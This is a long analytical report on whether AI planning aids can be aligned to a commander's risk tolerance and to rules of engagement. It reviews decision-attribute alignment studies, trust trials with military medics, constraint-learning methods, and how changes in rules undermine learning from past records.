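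*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team measures people's decision attributes. Participants take psychometric tests of traits such as risk aversion and deference to rules, then work through short triage scenarios, each designed to bring out one attribute. The team records the full distribution of each person's answers instead of a single average, because two people with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose one medic always chooses the middle option on a scale from 0 to 1, while another chooses each extreme half the time. Both average 0.5, but software that copied the first medic would never make the second medic's choices.

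To compare a person's spread of answers *P* with a system's spread *Q*, the team uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

*KL* is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and *M* is the average of the two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The two medics score 1 even though their averages are equal.

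Early analyses by Cohn and colleagues suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person per scenario. That was too many for the experiments, so they asked fewer and smoothed the results with kernel density estimation, which replaces each answer with a small hump and adds the humps together. Smoothing makes small sets of answers easier to compare, but it can't show how a person would have answered the questions they weren't asked.

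Cohn and colleagues also treat the attributes as stable. In their example, a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible starts with the patients most likely to survive, then turns to the critical cases once enough of the others are safe. The medic acts on the same value throughout, even though the behaviour changes. This reading is sensible, but an analyst can attribute almost any change in behaviour to context, which makes the assumption of stability hard to disprove. The stability of a measured risk attribute therefore needs to be tested separately.

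### Prompting a language model to be cautious

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's best-known method for steering a language model. The researchers wrote 62 triage questions covering six attributes, with answers that showed a high or low level of the attribute. Eight of the questions concerned risk aversion, which they defined as a preference for actions whose possible outcomes vary less, even if the average result is somewhat worse. The researcher who wrote each scenario labelled the answers, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

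In one risk question, six casualties reach a field hospital where a medic has only an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three patients and leave three to the assistant, which gives three a high chance of survival and three a low one. Or the two can work on all six together, which gives each patient a moderate chance. The answer key counts dividing the patients as the risk-averse choice.

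Whether that is right depends on which loss the medic fears. Suppose patients' chances of survival are 90% and 10% if the medic divides them, and 50% for everyone if the two work together, and that patients' outcomes are independent. Three patients survive on average either way. Dividing them makes the total more predictable, with a standard deviation of 0.73 survivors instead of 1.22, which fits the definition. But the chance of losing three or more patients is about 80% if the medic divides them and 66% if the two work together. A medic determined not to lose three or more patients would therefore choose to work together, and would count as a risk-taker under the key.

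To steer the model, Hu and colleagues put a description of the target attribute in its instructions. They then had the model answer each question five times with those instructions and five times with instructions for the opposite attribute. Each answer given under the target instructions counts as a vote for that option, and each answer given under the opposite instructions counts as a vote against it:

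$$\text{score}(c) = n_{+}(c) - n_{-}(c)$$

Here *n₊* and *n₋* are the numbers of times the model chose option *c* under the target and opposite instructions. The subtraction corrects for a model's tendency to choose the same option whatever its instructions. Suppose the target is caution. Told to be cautious, a model picks A three times and B twice. Told to be bold, it picks A all five times. A simple majority of the cautious answers would choose A, but the scores are −2 for A and +2 for B, so the system chooses B, the option the model picked more often when told to be cautious than when told to be bold.

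With no target in its instructions, the best model, a version of Llama 2, matched high targets 49.4% of the time and low targets 50.6%, averaged over all six attributes. Describing the target raised these figures to 79.6% and 76.1%, and the votes for and against raised them to 83.0% and 86.4%. Using only the five votes in favour gave results no better than a single prompted answer, so the improvement from voting depended on the opposite instructions.

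Risk aversion and utilitarianism were among the harder attributes to match, according to the paper's main text, although fairness is described as the hardest in an appendix. Eight questions are too few to rank the attributes firmly. The voting did not help with high risk aversion.

A matching answer can also come with the wrong reason, much as some of Shattuck's officers matched their commander by coincidence. In the field hospital, the model aligned to high risk aversion chose to divide the patients, as the key required. Its explanation, that treating all six together would probably lower overall survival, concerns the average outcome, whereas the definition of risk aversion concerns how much outcomes vary. The system picked this explanation at random from those that accompanied the chosen answer, so it may be weak evidence of how the model reached its choice. A commander who relied on it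 would still be misled about how the system handles risk.

### Newer models on the same questions

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave the triage questions to newer models in *ALIGN*. They described the target in the instructions but did not use votes against the opposite target. They also tested Kaleido, a model trained to judge which human values bear on a choice.

| Model | Accuracy on risk aversion | Average over all six attributes |
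|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.5% | 75.3% |
| Kaleido-XXL | 87.5% | 82.6% |

Without a target, the four general-purpose models all scored 50% on risk aversion, because a model that gives the same answer whether the target is high or low is right for exactly one of the two. Telling Llama-3.1-8B the target did not improve its score. If each of the eight questions counts once for each target, Llama-3.3-70B got ten out of sixteen right, which random guessing would equal or beat about 23% of the time. The two best models got fourteen, which is very unlikely to be luck. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. But two of them were good at matching attributes in general and poor at matching risk aversion, so a high average score is not enough reason to trust a system to match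 a person's attitude to risk.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, found frequent errors in how the answers to the original questions matched the attributes, and replaced the set with 200 questions that people had checked. Their method has the model list the facts relevant to each option, weight them according to the target, discard the trivial ones and add up the rest. With this method, GPT-4o matched high targets 90.5% of the time and low targets 68.0%. These averages cover all the attributes, so the gap may be larger or smaller for risk aversion. An aid with such a gap on risk would follow a cautious commander's wishes more faithfully than a bold one's, or the reverse, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

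### Learning from labelled cases

The programme has also used case-based reasoning, an older technique in which software handles a new problem by looking up similar ones. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* presents one such system, designed to explain its decisions in terms people could follow. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version by Molineaux and colleagues works.

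In training, the software takes questions with known answers and lists the options for each. It analyses the options with simulations, probability estimates and rules of thumb, and stores the results together with the attribute level of the person who would choose that way. It also learns which features matter most when judging whether two cases are alike. Given a new question, it finds the stored cases closest to each option *d* and averages their attribute levels *kᵢ*, giving closer cases a larger weight *wᵢ*:

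$$\hat{k}(d) = \frac{\sum_i w_i k_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

It then picks the option whose estimate is nearest the target. If four insurance plans have estimated risk tolerances of 0.05, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, and the customer's target is 0.5, the software picks the plan at 0.40.

This method learns from past decisions, but each case comes labeled with a number for the risk tolerance behind the choice. A headquarters' files don't include that number. To use the method on old mission files, an analyst would first have to label every decision with the commander's tolerance, which is what the planning aid is meant to infer.

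### The moderate customer

Mainali and colleagues compared this system with GPT-4 and GPT-5, both steered by votes for and against. Each system chose health insurance plans for three invented customers. Alex avoids risk entirely (0.0), Brie is moderate (0.5) and Chad is highly tolerant (1.0). A risk-tolerant customer might take a plan with a low monthly premium and a high deductible, the amount the patient pays before the insurer does. Each system answered 1,000 test questions per customer, with four plans to choose from.

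The three systems' overall accuracy was almost identical, at 89.2% for case-based reasoning, 89.5% for GPT-5 and 89.2% for GPT-4. All three were most accurate for Alex. The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad but less accurate for Brie, whose attitude to risk fell between theirs. The case-based system was more accurate than the language models for Brie.

The overall figure of 89.2% is the average of the three customers' scores, which limits how large the drop can be. If GPT-4 had been perfect for Alex and Chad, its score for Brie would have been about 68%, and any errors on the other two would make Brie's score higher. Even 68% is far better than the 25% expected from guessing among four plans, but it would mean a wrong plan in nearly one case out of three for Brie, the customer in the middle.

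Mainali and colleagues suspect that language is part of the problem. It is easy to describe someone who always avoids risk, but hard to describe a moderate person without borrowing words from both extremes. The voting may also have contributed. When the system chose a plan for Brie, the instructions for Alex and Chad produced votes against the plans they favoured, and a moderate customer will often want the same plan as one of them. Suppose Brie's instructions produce three votes for plan B and two for plan C, while Alex's produce three votes against B and Chad's produce two against plan D. Plan B ends with a score of 0 and plan C with 2, so the system gives Brie the plan that her instructions favoured less. The researchers did not vary the voting rules, so it is unknown how many of the errors the voting caused.

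The answers scored as correct for Brie are questionable because no moderate person gave them. The original dataset labelled customers as high or low on two traits, risk tolerance and the wish for a wide choice of services. The researchers placed the four combinations on a single scale, at 0.01, 0.34, 0.67 and 1.0, and trained a neural network to assign a risk tolerance to every plan. If the labels list risk tolerance first, as the dataset's description does, 0.34 stands for a cautious customer who wants many options and 0.67 for a bold one who wants few. Brie, at 0.5, falls between those two and may not resemble a real person with moderate views on risk, so the language models could have lost points for not matching unrealistic answers.

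A planning aid that handles only "cautious" and "bold" well would be weakest in the middle of the risk scale, where most real guidance probably falls. Three of the five levels on the U.S. Air Force's scale (moderate, significant and high) lie between the extremes, and a commander who wanted no risk at all would seldom approve a combat mission.

One possible remedy is to have a language model score the options and a formula choose between them. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model scores every option on each attribute from 0 to 1, using five similar worked examples as a guide. Software then selects the option whose scores are closest to the target. A moderate target can be set at 0.5, so nobody has to describe a moderate person in words. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from an internet forum and on ratings of chatbot replies, not on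 triage or risk, so the results do not show whether a model can tell a 0.4 plan from a 0.6 plan when the two differ in expected losses.

### Whether people trusted a system that matched them

The programme's main question is whether people will trust a system that shares their priorities. McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested this with 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The evaluators measured four attributes: favouring patients who were not to blame for the situation, favouring one's own unit, protecting one's own safety, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. Personal safety is the closest of these to risk tolerance, but it concerns danger to the medic, while a commander's limit on risk mostly concerns danger to other people.

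The evaluators paired each participant with the most and least similar of the available targets. Participants then saw decisions from systems aligned to those two targets and from a baseline system with no target, and rated how much they trusted each system. Elsewhere in the evaluation, some targets were synthetic and others came from real participants. The aligned systems matched their targets better than the baseline did on all four attributes.

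Alignment predicted trust only modestly. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so alignment was associated with about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, those who delegated chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

These results are compatible. Suppose one medic trusts software in general and rates the aligned system 4.2 and the baseline 4.0, while a sceptical colleague rates them 2.1 and 1.9. Most of the variation in these ratings comes from the difference between the medics, so the correlation with alignment is weak, yet both would pick the aligned system. The 85% figure shows that the preference was consistent, but not that it was strong. Because it leaves out anyone who preferred not to delegate, and the choice was between two pieces of software, it also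 can't show how many medics would rather have decided for themselves.

The most encouraging result for measuring commanders comes from a separate test in virtual reality. Participants' attribute scores from the written questions predicted some of what they did in a freer, more realistic triage exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and their evacuation decisions. McVay and colleagues do not give the size of these effects, but even a modest effect would mean that answers to invented questions can help predict how a person acts outside the questionnaire.

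*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with 263 civilians, also found that agreement raised trust. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's triage decisions matched the participant's own. Explanations helped most when the AI already agreed with the participant. The participants had no medical training, so their trust doesn't show whether the decisions were medically sound. If a commander likes an aid because it agrees with them, that likewise doesn't show that its advice is sound.

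Researchers at Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, ran a related trial at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. They measured medics' attributes in desktop scenarios and in virtual reality. They then showed the medics decisions from a simulated lead medic whose priorities either matched theirs or did not, and asked whether they would delegate to that medic. Participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. This kept any general dislike of software out of their answers, but it means the trial tested trust in an apparent colleague, whereas a commander would know that the planning aid was a machine. Dstl's March 2026 announcement, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gave no findings, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

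### The second phase and cyber defence

In the Moment's second phase began in April 2025, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors. It adds cyber security to triage and aims to raise the preference for delegating to aligned systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. The 85% among McVay's delegators equals that goal, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The second phase also aims at delegation with no human supervising the decision, which goes well beyond an AI planning aid that leaves the decision to the commander.

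Kitware's researchers published work on cyber defence in October 2026, under the same contract number as the company's work on In the Moment. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained software to defend a simulated computer network, then steered it towards one of three priorities: keeping data secret, keeping data unaltered, or keeping services running. The steering mixes two sets of action probabilities:

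$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}$$

The first set, π_RL, comes from the trained defender, and the second, π_align, favours actions that serve the chosen priority. α ranges from 0, where the defender ignores the priority, to 1, where it follows only the priority. An operator can change α during an attack without retraining. The researchers compared fixed settings of α with a defender that had learned the priority in training, and with one that switched α from 0 to 1 whenever it detected a compromised server relevant to the priority.

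| Defender, with secrecy as the priority | Steps that served the priority | Reward (0 is best) | Loss of resilience (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the priority (α = 0) | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixes equally (α = 0.5) | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Follows only the priority (α = 1) | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Learned the priority in training | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |
| Switches after a compromise | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |

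The reward covers the rest of the network, and the loss of resilience measures damage to the servers that matter for secrecy and the other two priorities. Following only the priority produced a perfect match, but it protected those servers hardly better than an equal mix did and more than tripled the penalty in the rest of the network. A headquarters that judged a planning aid only by how often it matched the commander's stated priority would miss a penalty like this.

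The defender that learned its priority in training looks best in the table, but it performed poorly on larger networks. With services as the priority, its share of matching steps fell from 89% on a network of 16 machines to 6% on one of 46, while the defenders steered during the attack kept their scores. This is some evidence for keeping a commander's priorities outside the trained model, where a user can see and change them. However, the evidence comes entirely from simulation. Nobody rated these defenders or delegated to them, and the researchers chose security goals as the priorities without measuring anyone's risk tolerance.

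### From a medic's profile to a commander's limit

In all these experiments, researchers gave the software an attitude to risk to match, which they had either measured in a real person, using questions written for the purpose, or made up for an imaginary one. The systems' success makes it plausible that an aid told to plan at moderate risk would change its choices in roughly the right direction. It is not evidence that an aid could infer a commander's limit from records of old missions, which were not designed to measure it.

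Even an accurate measure of a person's risk tolerance does not establish how much risk they would accept in a particular decision. A score of 0.3 places them on a scale between the most cautious and the boldest answers to a set of questions. A staff planner cannot tell from that score whether a 10% chance of losing a bomber is acceptable. To find out, someone would have to ask the commander about bombers. Cohn and colleagues expect their methods to carry over to other military fields, including rules of engagement, but their own work was on triage.

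A fair trial would put such questions to serving commanders and have one system use their answers to predict their later decisions on real plans, including the plans they refused. A second system could make the same predictions from the commanders' old files, and a third from only the limit each commander had announced. The questions would have to improve the predictions enough to justify the time they took. In Smith's Operation Blue Sword, the carrier and its escorts have separate limits, so the commander might need to set six over three phases. If measuring each limit took 30 questions, the low end of what Cohn and colleagues thought an accurate profile needed, the commander would have to answer 180.

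## Can rules of engagement be learned from examples?

Rules of engagement should be easier for a planning aid to obtain than a commander's risk limit, because a competent authority has already written them down. A developer might still try to learn them from past decisions, because militaries usually classify the real rules and may spread them over several orders, and some key terms depend on how officers apply them. Software can learn some prohibitions from examples, mainly those against things people would otherwise do often. It does much worse with rules for rare cases and rules that have just changed.

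### How the rules are built

The fullest public model is a teaching text, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which gives a numbered menu of rules that any country can use. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and U.S. armed forces. Series 23, for example, covers warning shots outside self-defence. Rule 23A prohibits them, 23B permits them near specified people or objects, 23C permits them as a way to make someone obey specified instructions, and 23D permits them generally. A headquarters picks the rule it wants and fills in the blanks.

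All rules of engagement need to cover self-defence, protecting others, giving warnings and carrying weapons. If a mission goes beyond self-defence, they also need to cover using force to accomplish it. In an armed conflict, they need to cover attacking military objectives and dealing with neutrals.

Commanders must generally assume that they may not take an action the rules don't mention, except in self-defence. But the handbook makes exceptions. Ships may exercise their normal freedom of navigation unless a rule restricts it. Troops may use artillery when someone can observe where the shells land, unless a rule forbids it, but unobserved fire requires a rule that permits it. A planning aid therefore needs the default for each subject as well as the rules.

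A higher commander can "retain" a rule, which means nobody may use it without that commander's approval. The approval may cover a single case, an area or a period. If a force commander approves one strike by telephone and the log records only the strike, software that learns from the log could infer that any battalion may order a similar one.

Self-defence can also make a log misleading. If the log leaves out why a unit fired, a lawful act of self-defence can look like permission for a planned attack, even though special limits on civilian casualties generally apply to planned attacks and not to self-defence. *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security*, a page from a Navy training manual, gives the U.S. policy that unit commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Cole and colleagues note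 that other countries treat unit self-defence as a right without an obligation, and that some let higher authorities limit it.

Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force, and it requires both the capability and the intention to attack. Possible signs include aiming a weapon, moving within firing range and ignoring a warning, but Cole and colleagues stress that no checklist can establish hostile intent. A warship's crew may change course to see whether an approaching boat follows. An approach that is normal in a crowded fishing ground could be hostile elsewhere.

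The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) contains the U.S. standing rules and replaced an edition from January 2000. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) describes these rules as a common template covering self-defence and force used to accomplish a mission. Commanders may add rules, such as a ban on destroying religious property. Other limits can come from a UN Security Council resolution or the order that starts the operation, so the complete set of rules may be spread across several documents.

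### Working back from what people avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer prohibitions from behaviour. Unlike the inverse reinforcement learning described earlier, which infers a person's goal, these methods usually start with a known goal and infer what stopped the person from pursuing it in the most direct way.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but an expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower one. Software given the expert's aim of arriving quickly, but no information about the lion, can infer from this route that something rules out the lower bridge.

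Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that people choose higher-reward paths more often, with some randomness. If *C* is a set of prohibitions, the probability of the observed paths *D* is

$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{\xi \in D} \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)}$$

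Here *R* is the reward for a path ξ, and *Z* is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the paths the prohibitions allow. If any observed path breaks a prohibition in *C*, the probability is zero. Otherwise, each prohibition makes *Z* smaller and the observed paths more probable. The best prohibition is the one that reduces *Z* the most, by ruling out high-reward paths, without ruling out any that people took.

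Suppose the lower bridge has a reward of 2 and the upper bridge 1. With no prohibition, a traveller takes the upper bridge about 27% of the time, so five travellers in a row would all take it about 0.14% of the time. If the lower bridge is forbidden, all five take the upper one. Five such journeys therefore make a prohibition a far more plausible explanation than chance, provided the assumed rewards are right.

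The prohibitions under consideration must be limited, because otherwise the best-fitting answer is always to forbid every action missing from the examples. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple prohibition at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the fit. In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated journeys, the method found most of the real prohibitions. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and the journeys would rarely have included that move anyway.

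They also tried the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. It located the obstacle but missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three squares outside it. In the grid tests, false prohibitions became less common with more journeys.

Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of possible prohibitions with a neural network, which can represent more complicated prohibitions. Their software learned from a simulated four-legged robot that part of the floor was off limits. The learned prohibition also worked for two other robots, one with a different body and one with two disabled legs. Two simpler methods also kept these robots out of the forbidden area, but they banned so much else that the robots scored worse than ones trained with no prohibition. A planning aid could likewise avoid every violation by rejecting most of the useful plans.

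*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of goals and prohibitions fit the same behaviour, and that fixing the goal reduces this ambiguity. For a robot crossing a room, the goal may be obvious. But if a commander sends no aircraft over a town, the software needs information about how much protecting the aircraft or keeping the mayor's support matters to the commander before it can infer a rule.

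The survey also distinguishes hard constraints, which must hold every time, from soft ones, which need to hold only on average. Rules of engagement are mostly hard. If a rule forbids any strike with more than five expected civilian deaths, a strike with 30 breaks it, even if five other strikes with none bring the average down to five. Software that learned the limit as an average would accept all six strikes.

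Recent methods rely less on examples of unsafe behavior. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only examples in which the expert obeyed the rules. Its software makes small changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would have earned a higher reward, the software treats it as probably forbidden, since a perfect expert would otherwise have chosen it. The proof behind this step assumes that the expert found the best permitted plan. If a staff overlooked a better route, the software could wrongly infer that the route was forbidden.

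Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the learned forbidden area matched the true one in four simulated mazes, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also used examples of possible violations. A planner using the learned maps still spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, but a planner using the true maps also spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut across corners.

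The software can learn a rule from much less data when it is given the rule's form. Zhang and colleagues specified that a robot could not go back beyond some point on a line, and the software estimated that point from a single journey. For one robot it put the boundary at −2.98, when the true value was −3. For another its estimate was −2.05, which would have forbidden a good deal of permitted ground. Their harder robot tasks, in which the form of the rule was not specified, used 50,000 recorded steps by an expert. A headquarters with a few hundred decisions would do much better to specify that the rule is a casualty threshold and have the software estimate its value than to have the software work out what kind of rule exists.

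### Why an action may be missing

Suppose an infantry company guarding a town keeps a record of 60 engagements, and four actions never appear in it. For each one, an analyst estimates how often soldiers would have chosen it if the rules had allowed it, then calculates the chance that it would still be missing from the record.

| Action that never appears | Times it was possible | Chance of choosing it, if allowed | Chance it would be missing even if allowed |
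|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar fire near the market | 60 | 10% | 0.2% |
| A costly guided missile fired at a lone motorcyclist | 60 | 0.5% | 74% |
| Firing on a mosque that snipers are using | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Naval gunfire | 0 | Any | 100% |

Only the absence of mortar fire is strong evidence of a prohibition. The missile was probably a poor choice, and naval gunfire was impossible because no ship was in range. A rule may well cover the mosque, but two cases are too few to tell. If no rule existed, there would still be a 25% chance that nobody fired in either case. It would take seven such cases without anyone firing to bring that chance below 1%, and another thousand ordinary engagements would not reduce it.

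Even the evidence about mortars depends on the 10% estimate. If soldiers would have chosen mortars only 1% of the time even with no rule against them, perhaps because they disliked firing near their own patrols, the chance of seeing none in 60 engagements rises to 55%. The analyst would need to know the soldiers' other reasons for avoiding mortars before inferring a rule.

The developer also has to choose how much evidence the software needs before it treats an action as forbidden. If it forbids everything missing from the record, it would reject naval gunfire when a ship arrived, perhaps while the company badly needed support. But if it requires strong evidence, it would leave the mosque unprotected. The second error is especially worrying because authorities often write rules for rare situations where a mistake could be disastrous.

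Violations cause the opposite problem. Scobee and Sastry's method requires every example to obey the prohibition. If the examples include one soldier firing a mortar near the market against orders, the method can't learn that prohibition. Someone would first have to find and remove the violation, which requires knowing the rule.

A headquarters could create some of the missing cases in exercises. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes software that chooses the starting points and goals of new demonstrations to learn as much as possible about an unknown constraint. For the company in the town, the software might choose ten exercises involving protected buildings and none involving an open road. But officers in those exercises would follow written rules, which the headquarters could give to the software directly.

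### When an order changes the rules

A change in the rules can immediately make much of the old record misleading. Under the U.S. policy in the Navy manual, once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, troops can attack it without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent, even if its behaviour has not changed.

Orders also change the limits on civilian harm. Besides the approval thresholds for Iraq and Afghanistan described earlier, U.S. commanders have restricted where troops may strike. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO and U.S. forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive telling leaders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be hurt, while preserving the right of self-defence. A record of strikes from 2008 would therefore have been a poor guide to what he would allow.

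In May 2013 President Obama required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured in U.S. counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. The Trump administration replaced that policy with a looser one in 2017, and the Biden administration tightened the rules again in 2022. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had relaxed limits on air strikes and commando raids. Training software on all the strikes since 2013 would mix decisions made under several policies.

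Israel's rules changed even faster. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The newspaper also reported that the limit had rarely reached ten in earlier conflicts with Hamas. A planning aid could not have inferred the new limit that afternoon from records of earlier strikes.

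A planning aid that learns from past decisions might take months to adapt to a new rule. Suppose officers used to approve strikes with ten expected civilian deaths, and a new order forbids more than five. The aid has records of 200 decisions about such strikes from before the order, all approvals, and 20 from after it, all refusals. If it gives every decision equal weight, it estimates a 91% chance of approval for the next such strike. At ten such decisions a week, the refusals will not equal the approvals until 20 weeks after the order. If a clerk instead enters the new limit directly, the aid's answer changes at once.

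Scobee and Sastry's method would never learn the new rule from the combined record, because the 200 old approvals all violate it. The method would work only if someone marked the date of the change and removed the earlier decisions.

The software could instead give old decisions less weight. Suppose each decision counts 5% less than the one after it. The 20 new refusals then make up

$$\frac{1-0.95^{20}}{1-0.95^{220}} \approx 64\%$$

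of the total weight, and the software would predict refusal after 14 decisions under the new rule. This is much faster, but the software also forgets rules that have not changed. A decision about a mosque made 100 decisions ago has only 0.6% of the weight of the latest one. Overall, the 220 decisions give about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones, and rare cases are the most likely to disappear.

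Detecting the change would preserve more of the old record. If officers used to approve 95% of strikes with ten expected deaths, the chance of three refusals in a row for such strikes would be 1 in 8,000 under the old rule. The software could then warn the staff that the rule may have changed. But the change affects only decisions about strikes between the old limit and the new one. If one decision in ten falls in that range, three refusals will take about 30 decisions. An alarm after two refusals would come sooner but cause more false alarms.

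A looser rule can be harder to detect than a tighter one. If the limit rises from five to 20 but planners keep proposing strikes below five, the decisions will look the same as before, and the software can't detect the change until someone approves a strike above five.

Learning a new rule from refusals is also somewhat circular, since the officers who refuse the strikes must already have read the order. Change detection is more useful for checking whether practice matches the order. If one battalion's approvals still fit the old limit two weeks after the order, its officers may not have received it, and a warning could prevent an unlawful or unauthorised strike.

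Liu and colleagues list changing constraints among the field's open problems, as most existing methods learn static ones. In their example, a fixed safe distance between cars learned in good weather could be dangerously short in bad weather. Most tests also take place in simulations. The survey describes work by Qiao and colleagues on sorting examples from several people who follow different constraints. That could help with the records of a coalition whose members have different rules, although it would normally be easier for the staff to give the force a table of each member's rules, as Cole and colleagues suggest.

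### Putting the written rules into software

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed an "ethical governor", software that checks a proposed attack before an armed robot can fire. Programmers write the law and the rules of engagement as prohibitions and obligations, and the governor allows an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The governor then looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep expected civilian harm to an acceptable level.

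Arkin and his colleagues showed in simulation that the governor could apply such rules to the situations they described. They did not show how often it would be right in combat, where a sensor might mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle. A planning aid could use the same kind of filter with less risk, because a person would see the result before anyone acted.

Much of the Sanremo handbook is already written almost like a program. A rule might require soldiers to identify a target visually and by two other listed means, and software can count those means. The handbook's model targeting checklist has ten yes-or-no questions, each leading to the next question, another action or an instruction not to attack. But software could answer some of these questions much more easily than others.

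| Question from the targeting checklist | What an answer needs |
|---|---|
| Do the rules or orders authorise the attack? | The current rules and approvals |
| Is the target on a no-strike or restricted list? | The current list |
| Do the rules permit any harm to civilians? | The current rules and targeting directive |
| Is the attack expected to harm civilians? | A forecast, with its uncertainty |
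| Would destroying the target offer a definite military advantage? | Judgement about the operation |
| Have planners taken all feasible precautions? | Judgement about what was feasible |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Judgement about harm and advantage |

Ordinary code is well suited to the first three questions. For example, a commander may prohibit attacks expected to kill more than a specified number of civilians, and software can compare the forecast with that number. If the forecast is wrong, however, the software can give the wrong answer even when it applies the rule correctly.

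A language model can read an order in plain English, without a programmer first translating it into code. A staff could give it a new order in the morning and ask which of the day's plans now need higher approval. The model could also cite the relevant rule to explain its answer. But it may misread the order or fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

Some terms in rules of engagement are easy to misread. In self-defence, "proportional" force means no more than the threat requires, whereas the proportionality rule for attacks concerns harm to civilians. A model that confused the two could approve a strike because the enemy was dangerous, without considering the harm to nearby civilians. Countries also define "direct fire" and "indirect fire" differently, so the model needs the definitions that apply to the military using it.

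If a model answers each of the checklist's ten questions correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it answers all ten correctly about 82% of the time. Some mistakes would only delay a lawful plan, but others would let a forbidden one through.

Drinkall's simulations, described earlier, measured what language models did by default, so they do not show how well a model would follow written rules. A headquarters could test this with pairs of plans that differ in one relevant detail, such as four expected civilian deaths in one and six in the other when the limit is five. It could then raise the limit to ten and see whether the model changed its answer on the second plan. The test should also include retained rules, subjects the rules do not mention, and plans whose lawfulness depends on whether troops are acting in self-defence. Running the same cases through ordinary code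 would show where the language model added anything.

Neither approach removes the need for judgement. Software can report that a boat is 400 metres away, has ignored two warnings and is still approaching, but whether this demonstrates hostile intent depends on what else is happening. The crew may be fishermen with a broken radio. Officers and legal experts also disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, so a model trained on their answers would have to learn whose answers to follow.

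Past cases can still help with these terms. When the boat approaches, a planning aid could show the officer earlier encounters in the same waters, including those where a suspicious boat turned out to be harmless. It could also show which warnings the other crews had understood. The officer could learn from these examples, but the software would not turn them into a rule that nobody had issued.

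## How well do explicit statements of risk work, and can learning fill their gaps?

A commander can write down a risk limit, as a higher authority does with rules of engagement, so that a planning aid does not need to infer it. But many written statements about risk are too vague to plan from, and even a precise limit is of little use if staff estimate the risk poorly.

Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the U.S. Pacific Fleet, told the two admirals leading his carrier forces, Raymond Spruance and Frank Jack Fletcher, to "be governed by the principle of calculated risk." They were not to expose their ships to attack by a superior enemy without a good prospect of doing the enemy greater damage. Rubel (2015), in *Deconstructing Nimitz's Principle of Calculated Risk*, uses "calculated risk" to mean a decision to go ahead without being sure of success,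 after analysing the odds and the consequences of failure.

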